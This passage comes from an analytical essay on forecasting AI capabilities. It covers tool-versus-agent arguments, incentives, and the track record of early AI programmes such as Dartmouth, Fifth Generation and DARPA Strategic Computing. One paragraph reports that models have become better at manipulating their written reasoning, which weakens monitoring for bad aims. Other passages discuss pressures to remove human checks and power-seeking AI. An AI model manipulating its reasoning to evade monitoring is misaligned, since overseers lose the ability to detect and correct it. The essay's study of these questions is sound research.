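A capability can be predictable even if no one set out to build it. Suppose four models, each larger than the last, can find a serious security flaw in 2%, 5%, 11% and 20% of programs. The increase is gradual, so someone who tested the first three models could have made a reasonable guess about the fourth. But the ability could still be a by-product of training on computer code, and no announcement may have mentioned it. It would then lower coverage as much as an ability that appeared suddenly.

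GPT-3's ability to do addition is an example of a capability that came as a by-product of general training. The model was trained to predict text, and Wei and colleagues observed that developers do not explicitly include such tasks in pretraining. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the ability grew gradually with model size, which is compatible with that observation.

Whether improvement is gradual matters much more to people responsible for safety, because a gradual rise gives them time to react. Van Adrichem and colleagues hope that better forecasts will help safety teams anticipate dangerous capabilities. But people have to test models to see a gradual rise, and someone who reads only laboratories' announcements would miss it as easily as a sudden one.

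### How much developers choose

The best objection to the by-product view is that developers choose what text goes into pretraining, which behaviour reinforcement learning rewards, and which tests a model must do well on before release. Even the decision to rely on general training was deliberate. Pachocki writes that around 2017, after several projects had benefited from more computing power, OpenAI increasingly organised its research around a few methods that would keep improving with scale.

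The choice of training data can make a large difference to what a model learns to do. Krajewski and colleagues trained most of their models on a mixture of 75% general web text, 15% computer code and 10% mathematics. They trained others only on C4, a standard collection of web pages. The models trained on C4 still improved predictably at general questions, but their answers to code and mathematics problems were no better than chance. Developers who add code to the mixture are in effect choosing to build a model that can program, even if they don't choose which programs it can write.

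This experiment doesn't show that leaving out the data would permanently prevent models from learning the skill. The largest C4 models used about 6 × 10²¹ operations, less than a third of the amount at which GPT-3's arithmetic scores jumped, though the comparison is loose because the tests were different. A larger C4 model might have learned some mathematics from ordinary web pages.

Changing the training data may also give developers more precise control over a model's capabilities than changing its design. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier finding that models with the same training data and loss have the same capabilities, even if their size and design differ. If so, a better design mostly lets developers reach a given set of capabilities sooner, and they have to change the data to get a different set. However, the evidence is mixed. *Forecasting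 Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially in their performance on tasks.

Developers have gained more influence over what their models can do since 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its *reasoning models*. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models on problems of their choosing, which the models work through in writing before they answer. Pachocki believes OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research if it concentrated on that, but it has given priority to automating AI research and work on alignment, which means getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers have little influence.

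Pachocki also describes limits on that influence. Current methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than skills that are hard to score, whatever developers prefer. Targeted training may also depend on existing general ability. Wei and colleagues describe an experiment in which extra training in following instructions made models with eight billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only a model with 68 billion. Another team soon got the technique to work in smaller models of a different design, so the threshold depended on the method as well as size.

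Training also still produces unwanted by-products. OpenAI checks how its models behave in new situations mainly by monitoring their written reasoning for signs of bad aims. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable, because better pretraining has made models much more capable without written reasoning and because models have become better at manipulating the reasoning they do write. OpenAI had tried to protect this monitoring since it first developed reasoning models, but the progress it was pursuing in other areas has weakened the method.

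Developers can therefore do a lot to promote a skill if they can name it, collect examples of it and score the results, but they have much less power to stop a broadly trained model from picking up other skills. OpenAI was in this position with GPT-4 in 2023. Reinforcement learning has since changed developers' ability to promote chosen skills more than their ability to prevent others. It should raise the hit rate for goals that are easy to score, without necessarily raising coverage.

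Bowman also concluded that attempts to predict capabilities from developers' economic incentives, values or personalities were likely to fail. That was easier to defend when a laboratory mostly chose how large a model to train. Laboratories now also choose which skills to reward, so knowing their reasons may help predict which capabilities arrive.

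## The view that incentives predict better than announcements

Laboratories often have commercial reasons for choosing which capabilities to develop. If the incentive view is right, a forecaster should ask who would pay for a capability and give less weight to what laboratories say they intend.

The long-running argument about "tool AI" is a good case for examining this view because people on both sides wrote down their expectations years before capable agents existed. They disagreed about whether advanced AI would remain a tool that gives advice or become an agent that acts.

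### Karnofsky's case for tools

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) why GiveWell did not recommend giving to the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute assumed an advanced AI would be an agent.

His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as a difference in their last instruction:

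1. Both calculate which action would do most to increase some quantity, given the data they have.
2. The tool then explains the result to a person, whereas the agent carries out the action.

Programmers can choose to build a tool if they can separate the calculation from the action that follows it. Karnofsky thought they could do this with nearly all existing software. For example, IBM's Watson answered questions by itself on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could as easily have listed its best guesses with a score for each. Karnofsky concluded that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work".

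Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before other teams did. He replied that anyone who did this would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of "shortsighted greed", and would be unlikely to slow down for the institute's safety theories either. He thought security measures to stop such people would be more useful. That may be good advice, but it doesn't show that people won't build agents, and forecasters who hold the incentive view would expect greed.

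Others objected that a tool might need to collect data, which is a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that the tool could recommend what to collect. Over time, people could give it more autonomy by dropping the human checks that had proved unnecessary. This is sensible engineering, but it can also turn a tool into an agent without anyone deciding that it should become one. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described routinely writing a program that answers a question, waiting until the answers are reliable, and then letting the program act with as little human input as possible.

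Another post, *Tools want to become agents*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. The AI is one of those resources and may be better at the job than the others, so the best plan may be to let it act.

### Gwern's case for agents

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, that agents would beat tools by being worth more to their users and learning better.

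The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because the parts that stay slow eventually take up most of the time. Suppose an AI system takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to approve it. The table shows what happens as the system gets faster.

| AI system's time | Person's time | Total | Time saved by removing the person |
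|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 10% |
| 0.9 minutes | 1 minute | 1.9 minutes | 53% |
| 0.09 minutes | 1 minute | 1.09 minutes | 92% |

The incentive to turn a tool into an agent grows as the tool improves, even if nobody's intentions change. The person using the tool does the same job throughout, but the gain from removing them grows from small to very large. In Gwern's example of high-frequency trading, if a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, a firm that keeps them can never more than double its speed by improving the rest of the system.

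Waiting for a person might still be worthwhile if they catch mistakes. Gwern responds with the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, people mostly picked from moves the computer suggested. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. But chess has fixed rules and a clear result, so it is unusually easy to see when a person has stopped helping. It could take much longer to see this in medicine or law.

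Gwern also points out that advice is usually only part of what people want. Drivers want to be at their destination, and directions are a poor substitute. Regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the change, "but the pressure will always be there".

The argument about learning has four steps:

1. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can choose to do nothing except give answers.
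2. Where taking actions helps, the agent can do better than the tool.
3. Actions help with learning, because a system can choose which examples to study, spend longer on hard ones and run its own experiments.
4. The best agent will therefore be at least as intelligent as the best tool, and probably more so.

The choice of examples can matter a great deal. Suppose a machine part fails above some temperature between 0 and 100 degrees, and engineers want to find that temperature to within one degree. Testing at random temperatures would take about 100 tests, but they need only seven if they start at 50, move to 25 or 75 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. In general, random testing needs a number of tests proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable error as a share of the range, while choosing each test based on earlier results needs about log₂(1/ε). Few real problems are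 this simple, but Gwern cites AlphaGo as a practical example. It became about as good as a professional by learning to predict the moves in human games, and then better than any human by playing against itself.

Gwern admits that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation, and he calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". The first step of the argument also assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

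The economic argument is the stronger of the two. Choosing which example to study is an action, but it's very different from buying someone a train ticket. Language models also gained many of their abilities by predicting fixed collections of text, which is close to what Gwern meant by a tool, though Gwern later added that GPT-3, trained this way, was surprisingly good at imitating agents. None of this affects the argument that customers will pay to have the whole job done.

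Gwern even disputes that Google Maps is a tool and suggests calling it a "secret agent". Google earns money when people use it and presumably keeps testing changes that might increase use. Drivers follow its routes, which alters the traffic, and their phones send back data about the result. Calling it an "agent" is a stretch, since Google's staff decide what to test and what to keep.

YouTube is a clearer case. Its recommendation system used to predict which video a viewer would watch next. YouTube replaced it with one that used reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of each recommendation. The lead researcher called this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. A company can make a change like this just because it wants people to watch more videos, even if it has no interest in building an agent.

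### What pushes developers towards planning

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) examines these incentives in more detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He describes three pressures towards building systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

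The first pressure toward systems that plan is usefulness. Launching a product or running an experiment means choosing actions by their likely results, often with little room for trial and error, so a system that can't do this will be of limited help. The second is the techniques available. Even if a task doesn't require planning, the most efficient way to automate many tasks may be to train one system that plans and understands the world, then adapt it to each task. The third is that planning might arise as a by-product of training a sophisticated system to do something else, such as predict text, without its developers intending this or even being able to tell.

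Carlsmith counts all of these as incentives. He compares them to a market for tables in which the cheapest material is flammable wood, so makers have an incentive to produce flammable tables even if customers would pay just as much for tables that don't burn. This suggests that forecasters could use incentives to predict things that announcements leave out. A furniture maker would announce tables without mentioning fire, but a forecaster who knew the price of wood could predict the fire risk. However, if every unplanned by-product of training also counts as an incentive, no record could count against the incentive view.

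Carlsmith puts most weight on usefulness, and writes that he would take substantial comfort from learning that planning systems were not uniquely useful. He gives several reasons why they might not be. Translating text and classifying proteins don't seem to need much planning, and specialised systems may need less of it than general ones. People have also often wrongly predicted that AI would need the abilities humans use for a task. For example, they might have expected self-driving cars to need a broad understanding of their surroundings, but the cars of 2021 had little.

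A planning system doesn't have to be a single model either. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's work with one system that proposes business plans, another that predicts earnings, a third that predicts whether a panel of judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth that divides the plan into tasks. Together they would run the company, although none of them has that goal. Drexler's collection of narrow services could therefore meet much of the demand for agents by functioning together as an agent. People could check the work as it passes between the systems, but Carlsmith expects pressure to remove these human checks as the rest of the process gets faster, much as in Gwern's argument.

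Profit is only one of the motives involved. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) list five factors that make more agentic systems more likely: economic advantage, military advantage, scientific curiosity and prestige, weak regulation, and agency that emerges from general improvements. They treat a system as more agentic the more it lets users leave the method to it, affects the world without a person in between, acts as though pursuing an objective, and plans ahead.

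Military competition can be particularly hard to resist. If one army speeds up its decisions by removing people from them, its rivals may feel they have to do the same, even if they would all have preferred to keep people in charge. Prestige, by contrast, gives researchers a reason to announce their aims as well as pursue them. Chan and colleagues quote Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who described creating beings far more intelligent than people as "a great and glorious goal". Here the incentive view and the stated goal lead to the same prediction, so a success can't show which was the better guide.

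Chan and colleagues also considered whether unreliable agents would put customers off, but they thought this barrier was weak compared with the hype and the money invested. They answered the charge that they were treating technology as inevitable by saying that people can campaign to ban a system while preparing for its harms. A forecast based on incentives is also conditional, because governments can change the incentives. Chan and colleagues complained that the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, regulated particular uses of AI and did not cover the development of agents.

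### How much independence pays

Katja Grace, who works on the research project AI Impacts, accepts that there is economic pressure to build systems that pursue goals. She doubts that this pressure leads to the relentless optimiser described in many arguments about AI risk, which would seize every opportunity to advance its goal, including ones its owner had never considered. Grace argues that if giving such a system the right goal is so difficult, the system will also cause its owner many smaller problems, and customers will prefer something less thorough.

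The table below illustrates her argument with invented numbers.

| System | Value of its work | Cost of side effects to the customer | Customer's gain | Harm to other people | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only gives advice | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Acts within limits | 16 | 3 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Pursues its goal by any means | 20 | 12 | 8 | 15 | −7 |

A customer would choose the system that acts within limits, although society would be slightly better off with one that gives advice. Grace similarly thinks the market will probably produce more agency than is best for everyone, because some of the harm falls on others, but she sees no reason to expect an extreme amount. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. An AI system working for Walmart might forecast sales and make strategic plans, as a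 manager would, without inventing a technology to control shoppers' brains.

Her argument depends on customers noticing the side effects and bearing enough of the cost, and on how well developers can control their systems. If developers reduced the customer's cost in the last row from 12 to 4, that system would become the best buy, with a gain of 16, even if the harm to everyone else stayed the same.

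Gwern and Grace therefore agree that incentives push towards more agentic AI, but disagree about how far. A system that carries out a long task with little supervision is behaving agentically even if it stays within limits, so the spread of such systems would fit both arguments. A forecaster could infer little from it about whether anyone will find it profitable to build a relentless optimiser.

### Bowman's two forecasts

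Two neighbouring passages of Bowman's survey seem to contradict each other. In section 9.2, Bowman uses economic incentives to predict that companies will deploy language models as agents. He expects this in areas such as software engineering and business strategy, where results are measurable, the work needs flexible planning, and standards and regulations are fairly loose. In section 9.3, he warns that forecasts based on incentives are likely to fail.

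Sections 9.2 and 9.3 can both be right, because 9.2 is about what companies will do with models that are already becoming able to plan, while 9.3 is about which abilities a new model will have. A company can choose to sell an ability once it exists, but demand alone can't create it. Plenty of people would pay for a robot that does the housework, but robots still fail at most household tasks.

Incentives seem to be a better guide to the broad direction of AI development than to the particular skills that come with it. A forecaster in 2022 might have inferred from incentives that OpenAI wanted GPT-4 to be good at programming, but not that it would also have an unwanted skill with biological weapons. Incentives are still useful to a forecaster, and software engineering did become one of the main uses for agents.

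Explanations written after a capability arrives are weak evidence for the incentive view, because it is easy to think of somebody who wanted it. Gwern's essay and Bowman's section 9.2 are better evidence because they made their predictions in advance. A fair test would also have to count the capabilities that people would have paid for but never got.

### Why announcements are poor evidence of motive

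Companies have incentives to make announcements as well as to build things. An ambitious goal can attract investors, staff and press attention, so a company may announce it without a clear plan to reach it. A company may also say little about a goal if disclosing it would help rivals or alarm the public. Some companies pursue profit while describing their purpose in other terms.

Sociologists have studied promises about technology for decades. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, helped define a field that treats these promises as part of how people bring a technology about. According to Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when its developers need investment but can't yet show that it is useful. Most announcements about advanced AI fit this description.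 The Expectations Network, a group of researchers founded in 2002, observes that early hype in new fields often far exceeds the results.

Announcements also influence one another. In *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations*, Harro van Lente describes technical development as full of informal predictions as well as formal ones. If ten laboratories announce the same goal, nine of them may be responding to the first, so a forecaster shouldn't count the announcements as ten independent judgements that the goal is achievable.

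A company can benefit from calling its model an "agent". Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue in *Agents without Agency* that the word can shift blame for harm from the company to the model. They also criticise Chan and colleagues for treating agency as a property models have in degrees, because they see it as something people attribute to one another and to machines. Whether or not they are right about that, a company's claim to have built an agent is weak evidence of what the system can do until someone checks.

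However, announcing a goal can make it more likely to be achieved, because investors supply money, engineers apply for jobs, and rivals start similar projects to avoid falling behind. This can happen even if the people who announced the goal were mainly trying to raise money.

Moore's law is the best-known example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year. He later changed this to every two years. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of the law, describes it as a tool Moore used to sell chips, push his own engineers and outcompete other firms.

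Intel could not keep up this pace alone, because it depended on other companies for materials and manufacturing equipment. Those companies would have taken a large risk by developing machines for chips that nobody else was ready to make. Moore and his associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and helped set up national and international roadmaps. With a shared timetable, each supplier could see what the others would need and when, and each chip maker had reason to expect its rivals to keep up. Moore said the law became something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress" (quoted in van Gerven, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*).

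IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* likewise calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy, but also credits engineers' hard work and market incentives. Expectations alone would not have been enough, since experts also promised nuclear-powered cars, which never arrived. Chip makers could already make components smaller, customers would pay for the result, and the roadmaps helped hundreds of firms do their parts on time. An announcement is more informative when it has this kind of support than when a single company makes it to attract investors.

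Even Moore's law may have a less impressive record than its reputation suggests. Mollick (2006) describes how companies turned its predictions into production targets, then took meeting those targets as proof that the law was valid. He found the praise for it "curiously out of place" compared with its actual performance. Moore's original prediction of doubling every year would count as a miss, and his later change to every two years made the law easier to meet.

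## Did academic and government programmes get what they announced?

Moore could revise his prediction when the industry fell behind it. A research programme seeking funding has less freedom to revise its goals, because its proposal usually records what it promised and by when. Three well-known programmes from the early decades of AI left such records, and two leading researchers published a dated list of predictions. We can use these to roughly test how often such promises and predictions came true.

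### A summer at Dartmouth

Artificial intelligence got its name from a funding proposal. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) suggested that ten men spend two months of 1956 working on the subject at Dartmouth College. They wanted to find out how to make machines "use language, form abstractions and concepts", solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. The Rockefeller Foundation gave them $7,500, according to Philanthropy Roundtable.

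The proposal promised only a "significant advance" on at least one of these problems, though people often remember it as a promise to build a thinking machine in one summer. The actual promise was more reasonable, but it is almost impossible to score. It is hard to name a capability that the summer itself produced. The most impressive program at the meeting was the Logic Theorist, which found proofs in mathematical logic, but Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had largely built it before the meeting.

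The proposal looks much better as a list of long-term goals. Machines now use language and solve many problems that once needed a person. The proposal even included the method, listing "neuron nets" third among its seven topics. Both AlphaGo and today's language models use neural networks. But a funder reading the list in 1955 had no way to tell that this topic would matter more than, say, randomness and creativity.

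The proposal was less accurate about the obstacles. McCarthy and colleagues accepted that computers might be too slow and have too little memory, but thought the main obstacle was that nobody could write programs that made full use of existing machines. Much of the later progress in language came from using far more computation on designs that hardly changed.

The proposal is the first of five cases in *The Errors, Insights and Lessons of Famous AI Predictions*, a 2014 study by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The proposers had good reasons for optimism, including real expertise, recent successes and a sensible division of the problem into parts, but they were still far too confident. The study is rather more favourable to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who argued in the 1960s that AI would soon run into trouble. Armstrong and his co-authors conclude that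 experts' judgement about AI dates is poor. Armstrong and Sotala had earlier collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third placed it roughly 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. The five cases can't be used to estimate how often predictions come true, because they were chosen for being famous.

### Four predictions for 1967

Simon and Newell's predictions were much easier to check. In November 1957, Simon gave a speech he had prepared with Newell, later published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). It contained four predictions for the next ten years.

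| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program settled the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996, and AI systems proved more important results in the 2020s |
| A computer will write music that critics consider to have real aesthetic value | Computers now write music that many listeners enjoy, but critics have never agreed on a date |
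| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about them | This has not happened |

None of the four predictions came true by 1967. The first three arguably came true eventually, but chess took 30 years longer than predicted.

Simon and Newell had some evidence for their predictions. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes their examples, which included a computer that played "a pretty fair game of checkers", another that designed small electric motors and a third that composed counterpoint. They also warned that there were still very few successful programs of this kind. But they wrongly assumed that a program that could do a simple version of a task would soon do the full version.

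They also expected progress to come from *heuristics*, the rules of thumb people use when they can't work through every possibility. Deep Blue used chess knowledge from grandmasters, but it won largely by searching far more positions than any human player could. A forecaster who judged progress by how closely programs reasoned like people would have been misled.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

The Japanese government's Fifth Generation project had far more money and much more exact goals. It was named for the computers that would follow four earlier generations, built with valves, transistors, and then two generations of integrated circuits. JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers* (1981), written by the committee that planned the project, set numerical targets for dozens of components and scheduled complete prototypes for 1990.

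Japan chose to pursue *logic programming*, in which a programmer gives the computer facts and rules instead of step-by-step instructions. Given the facts that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yui's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Aiko is Yui's grandmother. Each step of this kind is called a logical inference. The planners thought that a computer with enough stored knowledge, and enough processors drawing inferences at the same time, could understand language, recognise speech and give expert advice.

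Computers of the time managed 10,000 to 100,000 inferences a second. The final target was 100 million to one billion, so even the lower figure required a machine at least a thousand times as fast. These are four of the targets, with rough dates for when any system reached them:

| Task | Final target in the 1981 report | Roughly when and how it arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 100 million to one billion inferences a second | 1992, with the project's own parallel machines |
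| Dictation | A vocabulary of about 10,000 words | 1990s, with statistical models of speech |
| Go | About the first amateur grade | Late 2000s, with programs that tried out many random continuations |
| Translation | 100,000 words with 90% accuracy, at no more than 30% of a human translator's cost | 2010s, with neural networks trained on translated text |

The date for translation is the least certain, because the report did not define 90% accuracy.

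By the time the project started in 1982, its central goal had narrowed. Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, describes it as a set of hardware and software technologies and a thousand-processor prototype capable of at least 100 million inferences a second. The project took 11 years instead of ten. Ishikawa (1993) reports in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* that it cost 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers.

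The project met its narrower goal. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, a review written for the project, Tärnlund puts the speed of its machines at about 100 million inferences a second, although he notes that these may not be quite the same inferences as in the original target. ICOT, the institute that ran the project, describes the machines in *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* as having the most powerful symbol processing in the world. The overview gives legal reasoning and genetic information as examples of applications, but does not mention a Go player, a dictation machine or a translator that met the 1981 targets.

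A reviewer could therefore score the project as a clear hit against the 1982 goal or as a string of misses against the 1981 list. Tärnlund said he was judging the project by its research plan, not by the wider vision that had "enthused an entire world". That vision is the fairer test of whether the announcement predicted what computers would be able to do.

Shapiro (1992), who had shared the project's belief in logic programming, wrote that ICOT had reached its technological goals but had not shown that logic programming was better than the alternatives. He blamed this partly on its researchers building applications to show off the system, and thought people who needed the applications should have built them instead. He also expected the software to fall out of use without continued support.

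*ICOT Evaluation Report* (Tick, 1992) reports that most foreign researchers saw the lack of commercially competitive hardware as the main failure of Japan's Fifth Generation project. ICOT, which ran the project, had tried to outperform ordinary microprocessors, but these got faster every year. When the project ended, much of its software still needed its special machines, so the government paid for two more years of work to make the software run on ordinary ones.

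Tick, who had worked at ICOT, thought few outsiders saw the project's most important success. It had trained a generation of computer scientists, encouraged them to publish and put engineers from rival companies in the same building. That is a real benefit, but not a capability that a forecaster could have predicted from the plan.

Warren argues in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* that nobody can plan basic research ten years ahead, and that the project's fixed milestones seem to have stopped researchers from changing direction. If he is right, a detailed public goal can make a programme easier to assess but less likely to succeed, because its managers keep pursuing a target that no longer looks sensible.

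### DARPA's three machines

Warren also credits the perceived Japanese "threat" with setting off rival programmes, including Alvey in Britain and the research consortium MCC in the United States. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, announced its own large programme in October 1983. *Strategic Computing* (1983) promised a new generation of "machine intelligence technology" within about a decade, and estimated that the first five years would cost $600 million. By 1993 the agency had spent more than $1 billion on the programme, according to War on the Rocks.

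The plan named three military applications: a vehicle that could travel and scout without a driver, an electronic "pilot's associate" that would help a pilot plan and respond to emergencies, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

DARPA had political as well as technical reasons for choosing these goals. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes a disagreement inside the agency, drawing on Roland and Shiman's history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (2002). Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to improve the underlying technology and let uses emerge. He saw little point in promising particular machines years ahead. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought Congress would not pay for a "technology base" unless it could see what the money would buy. Cooper won, so the announced goals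 reflected what DARPA thought Congress would fund as well as what its researchers thought they could build.

The pilot's associate shows that a project can appear to go well for years and still fail. Early studies divided the job among five *expert systems*, programs made of rules written with the help of specialists. These would handle mission planning, the state of the aircraft, the surrounding situation, tactics and communication with the pilot. In 1986 DARPA awarded $13.2 million to a team led by Lockheed and $8.8 million to one led by McDonnell Aircraft, and the companies agreed to pay half the development costs.

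In March 1988 Lockheed's system flew a simulated mission in which it dealt with a stuck fuel valve, made a new plan when the situation changed, and advised the pilot on how to escape an attack. But it needed 180 minutes of computing for 30 minutes of flight, which made it six times too slow for a real cockpit. DARPA was not worried, because it expected faster computers to close the gap, and computers did improve about as quickly as it had hoped. The Air Force was pleased with the demonstration and hoped to have the system in aircraft within three years. After another successful demonstration in November 1989, the Air Force moved the project into further development. By about 1991 it was clear that the system would not reach aircraft, and nobody ever finished it.

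The driverless vehicle could follow roads slowly in the mid-1980s, but DARPA abandoned it before the decade ended. In 2004 the agency tried again with a race across the Mojave Desert, which no vehicle finished. Five completed a similar course the next year. The winner, from Stanford University, relied on laser sensors, satellite positioning and software that learned to recognise drivable ground. It succeeded about 12 years after Strategic Computing ended, without the hand-written rules central to the original plan.

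The battle management project came closest to delivering on time. The US Pacific Fleet used one of the project's expert systems to help track which ships were ready and plan replacements. The system was a useful planning aid for headquarters, but much less than a machine that could help run a battle.

Some of Strategic Computing's supporting technologies also did well, including speech recognition. The programme aimed for a system that could understand 10,000 words in an office, or 500 in a noisy place. By 1987, Carnegie Mellon University had a system that could recognise 1,000 words as a person spoke, with more than 90% accuracy. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme produced significant technological successes but never achieved machine intelligence.

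### Right about the destination?

The goals above include 11 that can be scored: four from Simon and Newell, the four Japanese targets in the table and DARPA's three applications. The Dartmouth proposal was too vague to score. Only the Japanese inference machine clearly met its goal by the end of its programme, which gives a hit rate of 9%. A generous judge could also count battle management, which would raise the rate to 18%. If deadlines are ignored, at least eight of the 11 goals, or 73%, have now been met.

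The delays varied too much for a forecaster to correct for them by adding a standard number of years. Dictation came less than a decade after Japan's deadline, the driverless vehicle 12 years after DARPA's, Go nearly 20 years after Japan's, and chess 30 years after Simon and Newell's.

These researchers therefore seem to have been right about which capabilities would arrive, but to have expected them too early and often by the wrong methods. The findings on timing and methods are fairly solid, although the 11 goals are not a random sample. People still discuss these programmes partly because they disappointed, so the list may understate how often programmes deliver on time, whereas the examples of Deep Blue and AlphaGo overstate it.

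Correctly predicting which capabilities would eventually arrive shows less foresight than it seems to, because most of the goals were things people could already do, such as translating, driving and playing chess. If machines eventually learn to do most of what people can do, almost any list of human skills will turn out to be correct. Simon and Newell's prediction about psychology, which concerned how a science would develop rather than a human skill, is the one that most clearly failed.

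It is also unclear whether choosing a better route would have helped. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that many of DARPA's goals were premature. A rough calculation supports this. JIPDEC reckoned that one inference took up to 1,000 ordinary computer instructions, so a machine doing 100 million inferences a second was doing the equivalent of at most 10¹¹ instructions a second. GPT-3's arithmetic scores jumped after about 2 × 10²² operations of training, which would take more than 6,000 years at 10¹¹ a second. The comparison is loose because instructions and arithmetic operations differ, but no reasonable adjustment would fit that much training into an 11-year project.

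Not every goal had to wait for enormous computers. Dictation and amateur-level Go needed far less computation than GPT-3, and new methods made a large difference to both. But a programme that commits to one approach for ten years has trouble switching when somebody else finds a better one.

### Tracing inventions backwards

People in other fields have also argued about whether research achieves its goals. In the 1960s, two US government bodies tried to settle the question by tracing finished inventions back to the research behind them.

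The Defense Department's Project Hindsight examined 20 weapons systems. Teams of scientists and engineers compared each with the older system it replaced and looked for the individual advances, or "events", that made the new one better. They found about 700. About 91% were advances in technology and 9% were in science. Nearly all the science had been done with a practical need in mind. Only 0.3% of the events, about two, came from undirected research, in which scientists want to understand something.

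In 1968 the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's undirected research, published a study called TRACES. It followed five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the video recorder and the electron microscope, through about 340 events. Of these events, 70% came from undirected research, 20% from research with a practical mission, and 10% from development.

Much of the difference comes from how far back the teams looked. Hindsight mostly covered roughly the 20 years since the Second World War, while TRACES went back 50 years or more and found that undirected research was most common between 20 and 30 years before an innovation. Hindsight's method would have missed most of that research. The choice of inventions mattered too, since an improved torpedo is likely to owe more to recent engineering than the first electron microscope did. Each study also favoured the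 kind of research its sponsor paid for.

The choice of how far back to look would also affect a history of AlphaGo. A history covering the 20 years before its first victory over a professional, in 2015, would include many people trying to build better Go programs and learning systems. Going back 60 years would add the Dartmouth proposal's "neuron nets", which had nothing in particular to do with Go.

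Hindsight and TRACES both started from successes, so they provide evidence about coverage but not about the hit rate. A study that starts from grants and works forwards can include the failures. In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017), Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat followed grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) over 27 years. About 10% led directly to a patent, but 30% produced articles that later patents cited. Grants for basic and applied research were about equally likely to produce such articles.

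*Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat, 2019) comes closer to comparing what funders wanted with what they got. The NIH usually funds research on a particular disease, so the paper could check whether patents that drew on the research were for the same disease. An extra $10 million of funding led to about 2.3 more patents by companies, but roughly half of the patents linked to NIH research were for a different disease from the one the grant was for. Patents are an imperfect measure of useful results, and a disease is a much broader goal than beating a chess champion. Even so, anyone who used the grants' stated purposes to predict where the research would be useful would have missed about half of the resulting patents.

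## Did projects that aimed at general AI get what they announced?

DARPA promised particular machines, and each NIH grant was for a named disease. Other projects have aimed at AGI. Researchers listed many of these before anyone knew which would succeed, so we can start with what the projects announced and check what happened, including for those that failed.

### A list of who was trying

The closest thing to a register of general AI projects' intentions is a pair of surveys from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) listed 45 active projects, and *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) listed 72.

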